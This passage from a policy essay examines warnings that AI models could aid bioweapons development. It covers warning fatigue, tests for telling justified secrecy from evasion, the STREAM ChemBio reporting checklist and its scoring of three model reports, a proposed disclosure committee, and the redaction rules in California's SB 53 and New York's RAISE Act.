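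Both could be right about their own time. The letters were a real attack and probably sustained funding for years, whatever people thought of the forecasts. As the attack receded into the past, the same warnings may have had less effect. But Mauroni offered no data on how officials responded, and attention could have declined because other problems seemed more pressing. He thought that combining bioterrorism with natural disease in one policy had led health agencies to concentrate on natural outbreaks, which are more common, and an agency could make that choice without being tired of warnings.

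### Signs of fatigue over AI

Mauroni has since made a similar complaint about AI in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, which opens with "Here we go again." He says there seems to be no end of articles about loners using AI to start a pandemic. Citing Leitenberg, he grants that an AI model without safeguards could help someone handle and grow an organism. But he argues that the warnings always leave out two harder problems, obtaining a suitable strain and spreading it effectively. He also asks which terrorist groups are supposed to want such a weapon.

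Mauroni's essay is better evidence of an unanswered objection than of warning fatigue. He sounds weary, as a fatigued reader would, but he was already sceptical in 2014, and showing fatigue would require evidence that someone used to respond to the warnings and now responds less. He also still reads them closely enough to object to particular steps, and he praised two recent articles for looking beyond AI-assisted pandemics to other threats.

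News outlets still cover the subject. Semafor published Matsakis's sceptical article in 2023, and in September 2026 it ran a short item, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026), which reported that technology companies were rushing to reduce the danger. Anthropic's five biology cases received national coverage later that month. But editors may publish a warning because it is dramatic, and coverage doesn't measure whether readers believe it.

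Polls show high and widespread public worry about AI, so people in general probably haven't stopped listening. But the polls are a poor test of whether people are tired of warnings about biological weapons, since someone may worry about AI because of jobs or fraud. Today's worry could also be lower than it would have been without years of warnings. Nor does worry always lead to action. In 2003 most Americans knew the colour of the terrorism alert, but fewer than one in ten had changed anything because of it.

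Polls of the public are also weak evidence about the specialists and officials who decide on safeguards and who hear far more of these warnings than anyone else. The September 2026 survey of national security experts suggests that most of them hadn't dismissed the subject, but a single survey can't show whether their concern was rising or falling.

The research on weather and terrorism alerts did not test warnings about AI, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured fatigue from repeated warnings about AI and biological weapons. Researchers could measure it without using hazardous information. They could ask the same officials the same questions every year, or have randomly assigned groups read different numbers of past warnings before a new one. Telling some groups which earlier forecasts had failed would help separate a cry-wolf effect from simple fatigue.

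## How to tell justified withholding from a shield

An outsider who reads a vague warning usually can't find out whether the missing material is dangerous, but can see how the speaker went about leaving it out. Someone who wants to protect the public has little reason to hide more than the hazard requires, while someone with a weak claim does. Five questions help to tell them apart, and an outsider can ask all of them without seeing the secret:

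1. Does the speaker give a reason for each omission, and does the reason fit what is missing?
2. Are harmless details missing too, such as the sample size, comparison group, scoring, pass mark and who ran the test?
3. Has anyone with no stake in the answer seen the rest?
4. Does the secrecy have an end date, or at least a date when someone will reconsider it?
5. Does the speaker hold reassuring claims to the same standard as alarming ones?

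The question about harmless details is probably the most useful, because an information hazard can't explain a missing sample size. Developers often write model reports under commercial deadlines, though, so the omission may be due to haste. An outsider can tell haste from evasion by asking for the number, which a hurried developer could supply in one email.

A reason for withholding an item fits if it would make sense even with nothing else withheld. Hazard is a fitting reason to withhold a marking scheme for weapons plans, and the protection of individuals is one for withholding a scientist's name. If a single phrase such as "for security reasons" covers everything withheld, readers can't check whether it fits each item.

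Outside reviewers add little credibility unless readers know who chose them, what they read and whether they were free to publish a disagreement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". Secrecy isn't the only reason outside checks are missing. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to disprove its main claim. The sample was tiny and one person classified all the papers, but outside checks seem to be rare even in research that has little to do with weapons.

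Some secrets, such as the sequence of a toxin with no antidote, should last indefinitely. A review date is enough for those, because someone must then justify the secrecy again.

Readers often forget to question reassurance, because a company that reports no danger seems to have nothing to hide. Zach Stein-Perlman, writing on LessWrong, recalled objecting that companies' reports did not support their claims that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Several of those companies later said their most powerful models might have such capabilities. The change doesn't prove the earlier claims were false, because the later models were more capable.

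None of this shows whether a warning is true. A scrupulous speaker can be wrong, and a careless one can be right.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues turned the question about harmless details into a checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025), which sets out what a model report should include about its chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups.

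| Group | Criteria | What a model report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The type of attacker and the ability under test; which scores would raise or remove concern; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version of the model; which safeguards were on; how testers tried to get its best performance |
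| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored and what help they had, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, a forecast, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any disagreements |

Most of this would be useless to an attacker. The main exceptions are the sample question and the methods testers used to get around safeguards.

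McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, one for each criterion, show how much a developer can say without naming an agent. One describes a threat model in which a few novices, with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, try to make an agent on the US government's list of the most dangerous ones. Another sets a pass mark of 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test. A lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence of that skill and means more testing is needed.

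The sample question has the pathogen, the trait and the steps blacked out. Readers can still see that the answer must have four parts, that one blacked-out passage is about 600 words long, and that the question is roughly average in difficulty. They can judge whether the test requires detailed planning or just recall.

If even a redacted version would be too dangerous, a developer can leave the item out without losing marks. It must say in the model report that it showed this specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party vouching for the item.

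One of the invented examples tests this rule. In it, a company reaches a fairly reassuring conclusion, partly from internal tests of 12 threat scenarios that it says it can't describe in detail because of information hazards. The company adds that six government specialists confirmed its risk rating using the same results, so readers have more than the company's word to go on.

A reviewer gives a report 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partially satisfies and 0 for each it does not. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies every criterion. This rule is demanding, but the points still distinguish a report with gaps from one that contains almost no information.

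The standard measures how fully a company reports a test, not the quality of the test, so a company could get full marks for a thorough account of a badly designed experiment. Critics would at least have the information they needed to point out the flaws. The standard also covers only benchmarks, though an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, including that researchers should disclose how they chose and designed the task, as far as information hazards allow.

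### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counts 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Each of 16 criteria was met at least partly by at least one report for at least one test. No report met any of the other seven.

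Individual tests did worse. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report. Because each report included details the others left out, the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

None of the three printed a sample question, although OpenAI had published a redacted one in 2024. The Opus 4 report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether these tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have worried that publishing questions would be hazardous or would contaminate later tests. But they argue that a company can black out the pathogen's name, and that publishing one question causes far less contamination than publishing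 a whole test.

Two of the gaps made a model look less worrying than it might have. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

The other gap was that OpenAI didn't warn readers of its o3 report that the easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test might hide an improvement. OpenAI used that version, in which the model picks a single answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When the test's makers used their harder version, in which a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI did state which version it had used, and the makers published their recommended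 method only after the o3 report came out.

These two examples show that omitting details unrelated to pathogens can mislead a reader about danger. They are selected examples, so they aren't evidence that omissions usually favour reassurance.

The scores have other limits. The scorers had helped write the standard, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment and accept that others might score some items differently. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. Anthropic's later report on Mythos 5.1, which gives cut-offs and names the test builders, would probably score higher on several criteria.

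### A committee to decide what stays secret

STREAM lets a developer withhold information if an outsider vouches for it, but doesn't settle who decides whether the secrecy is justified. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) proposes a procedure for making that decision.

A committee would review each restriction. It would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. If the research supports a decision to release a model, the committee must be a formal body with standing members and minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments. The members would give their reasons in a signed form with five parts:

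- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, summary or controlled access would reduce the danger
- which level of disclosure the committee chose, from full publication to delayed release
- the date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

If any part is missing, the committee has grounds to refuse the restriction. A public log would then record the kinds of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the review date and the members' names, but not the material itself.

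Anyone could appeal against the restriction, the choice of committee members or a failure to lift the secrecy after the review date. A second committee would hear the appeal, and at least half its members would have to be new. Appellants wouldn't have seen the secret, but they could still point to a member's conflict of interest or a review date that had passed.

The paper acknowledges that the procedure requires money and staff time. A company that adopted it alone would bear a cost its competitors did not, so the paper suggests that journals, funders or regulators require it of everyone. Exploratory research would have lighter requirements. A developer could also reduce the cost by asking for one decision on a whole category, such as all questions that name a pathogen.

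Delay may be harder to solve. The procedure sets no deadline for a decision, so a model may be out of date before the committee finishes. Keeping the material secret until the committee decides is a sensible default, but it rewards a developer for being slow. Requiring the developer to publish at least the harmless details by a deadline would remove much of that reward.

The most serious objection is that the procedure doesn't specify who appoints the reviewers, and one of them is the lead researcher, who has an interest in the outcome. When the knowledge is proprietary, a company can use its internal safety team in place of the outside expert, although the paper still requires a named external reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. Biosecurity is also a small field, so even reviewers from different institutions may share a funder and a threat model. A committee would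 be more credible if a critic of the developer could nominate one member, subject to the same confidentiality rules.

The public log carries a small risk, because attackers can infer from an entry that something worth hiding exists. Broad categories would limit this risk, and a company that has issued a public warning has already revealed that such information exists.

Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works. The paper reports a trial of its scoring system on eight published papers, mostly by one author, but the trial did not test the committee. The procedure was also designed for research on AI alignment, so biologists would need to adapt it.

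### What the law lets developers redact

California already requires some explanation. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law lets developers redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

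The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The clause doesn't specify whether each redaction needs its own justification. If one general notice is enough, readers still couldn't tell whether a particular redaction hides a hazard or a trade secret, which was the problem with Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*.

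The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same grounds for redaction, duty to explain and five-year rule. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to publish a compliant document. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the two states require identical transparency reports.

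Both laws also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The same rule covers exaggerated danger and false reassurance.

But the laws require less than STREAM does. They require only summaries, so a developer can leave out a sample size without redacting anything, and doesn't have to explain the omission. Neither redaction clause requires an independent person to read the full version or sets a date for releasing it. State officials receive confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but these may omit the same details as the public report.

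Both laws also exclude risks posed by information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a "substantially similar form". A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a chatbot's answer if every fact in it is online. A critic could reply that scattered facts are not substantially similar to an assembled plan.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on companies giving documents to a regulator. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code's transparency chapter requires companies that sign to keep technical documentation for at least ten years and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The code recommends publishing the documentation but doesn't require it, so a company that keeps it private has no redactions to explain to the public. A separate chapter on safety and security applies only to what the European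 Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

### Rewriting a vague warning

A developer could answer most of an outsider's questions in one paragraph. Here is an invented warning of the familiar kind:

> Our tests show that our newest model could give meaningful help to people seeking biological weapons. For security reasons, we cannot share details.

And here is a version that an imaginary company could publish instead:

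> We tested whether our model helps people with a biology degree but no laboratory experience plan how to produce a known, contagious pathogen. We randomly assigned 120 people to work for two days with either the internet alone or the internet and our model, with its safeguards off. Nobody did any laboratory work. Four outside specialists marked the plans out of 100 without knowing who had used the model. The internet group averaged 31 and the model group 43, a difference of 12 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 19). Before the test, we decided that a difference of 15 would count as serious. The measured difference was smaller, but the true effect could be above 15, so we are adding safeguards. We are withholding the pathogen's name, the plans and the marking scheme because they could help an attacker. A government institute that we did not pay has seen all of this material, and its own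 statement on our conclusion is attached. In 12 months, we will reconsider what we withhold.

The second version names no organism, method or weakness in the safeguards. Both versions confirm that the model helps, but the first makes the help sound greater. A would-be attacker who reads the second also learns that the average plan scored less than half the marks.

Readers can now disagree about specifics. A sceptic can object that a written plan is far from a working weapon, a more worried reader can point out that the confidence interval extends well past 15, and others can argue for a different threshold. If the result had been reassuring, the company could have used the same paragraph with different numbers.

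### Three cases

The same questions give different answers for Anthropic's five biology cases, Microsoft's Paraphrase Project and the experts who refused to give David Thorstad details.

| Question | Anthropic's cases | Paraphrase Project | Thorstad's experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reason fit? | For names, yes; for the number of worrying efforts, no | Yes | For refusing a critic, yes; for refusing a confidential review, doubtful |
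| Are harmless details available? | Many, with gaps | Yes | Hardly any |
| Has a disinterested outsider seen the rest? | Authorities saw one case, but their verdict is not public | Approved researchers can apply to see it | None that Thorstad knew of |
| Is there an end date? | None given | No date, but a condition: release once the risk falls | None given |
| Is reassurance held to the same standard? | No; it rests on the same unpublished chats | Yes; the team published the limits of its fix | Not applicable, as they offered none |

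The Paraphrase Project does best, though it had the easiest task, because its team could fix much of the problem before publishing. The system that holds its restricted data isn't fully independent, since Microsoft's team funded it.

Anthropic's record is mixed. It hasn't said how many worrying efforts there were, and no outside verdict has been published. Those omissions count against it more than the missing names do. The company's statement that Claude gave mainly clerical help in the avian influenza case deserves as much scrutiny as its alarming claims, because readers can't check either.

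The experts Thorstad describes do worst, but the evidence comes only from Thorstad, and a private conversation doesn't carry the same duties as a public report. Without revealing any secret, the experts could have said how many people had independently worked through the threat and named someone outside their circle they would trust to review it.
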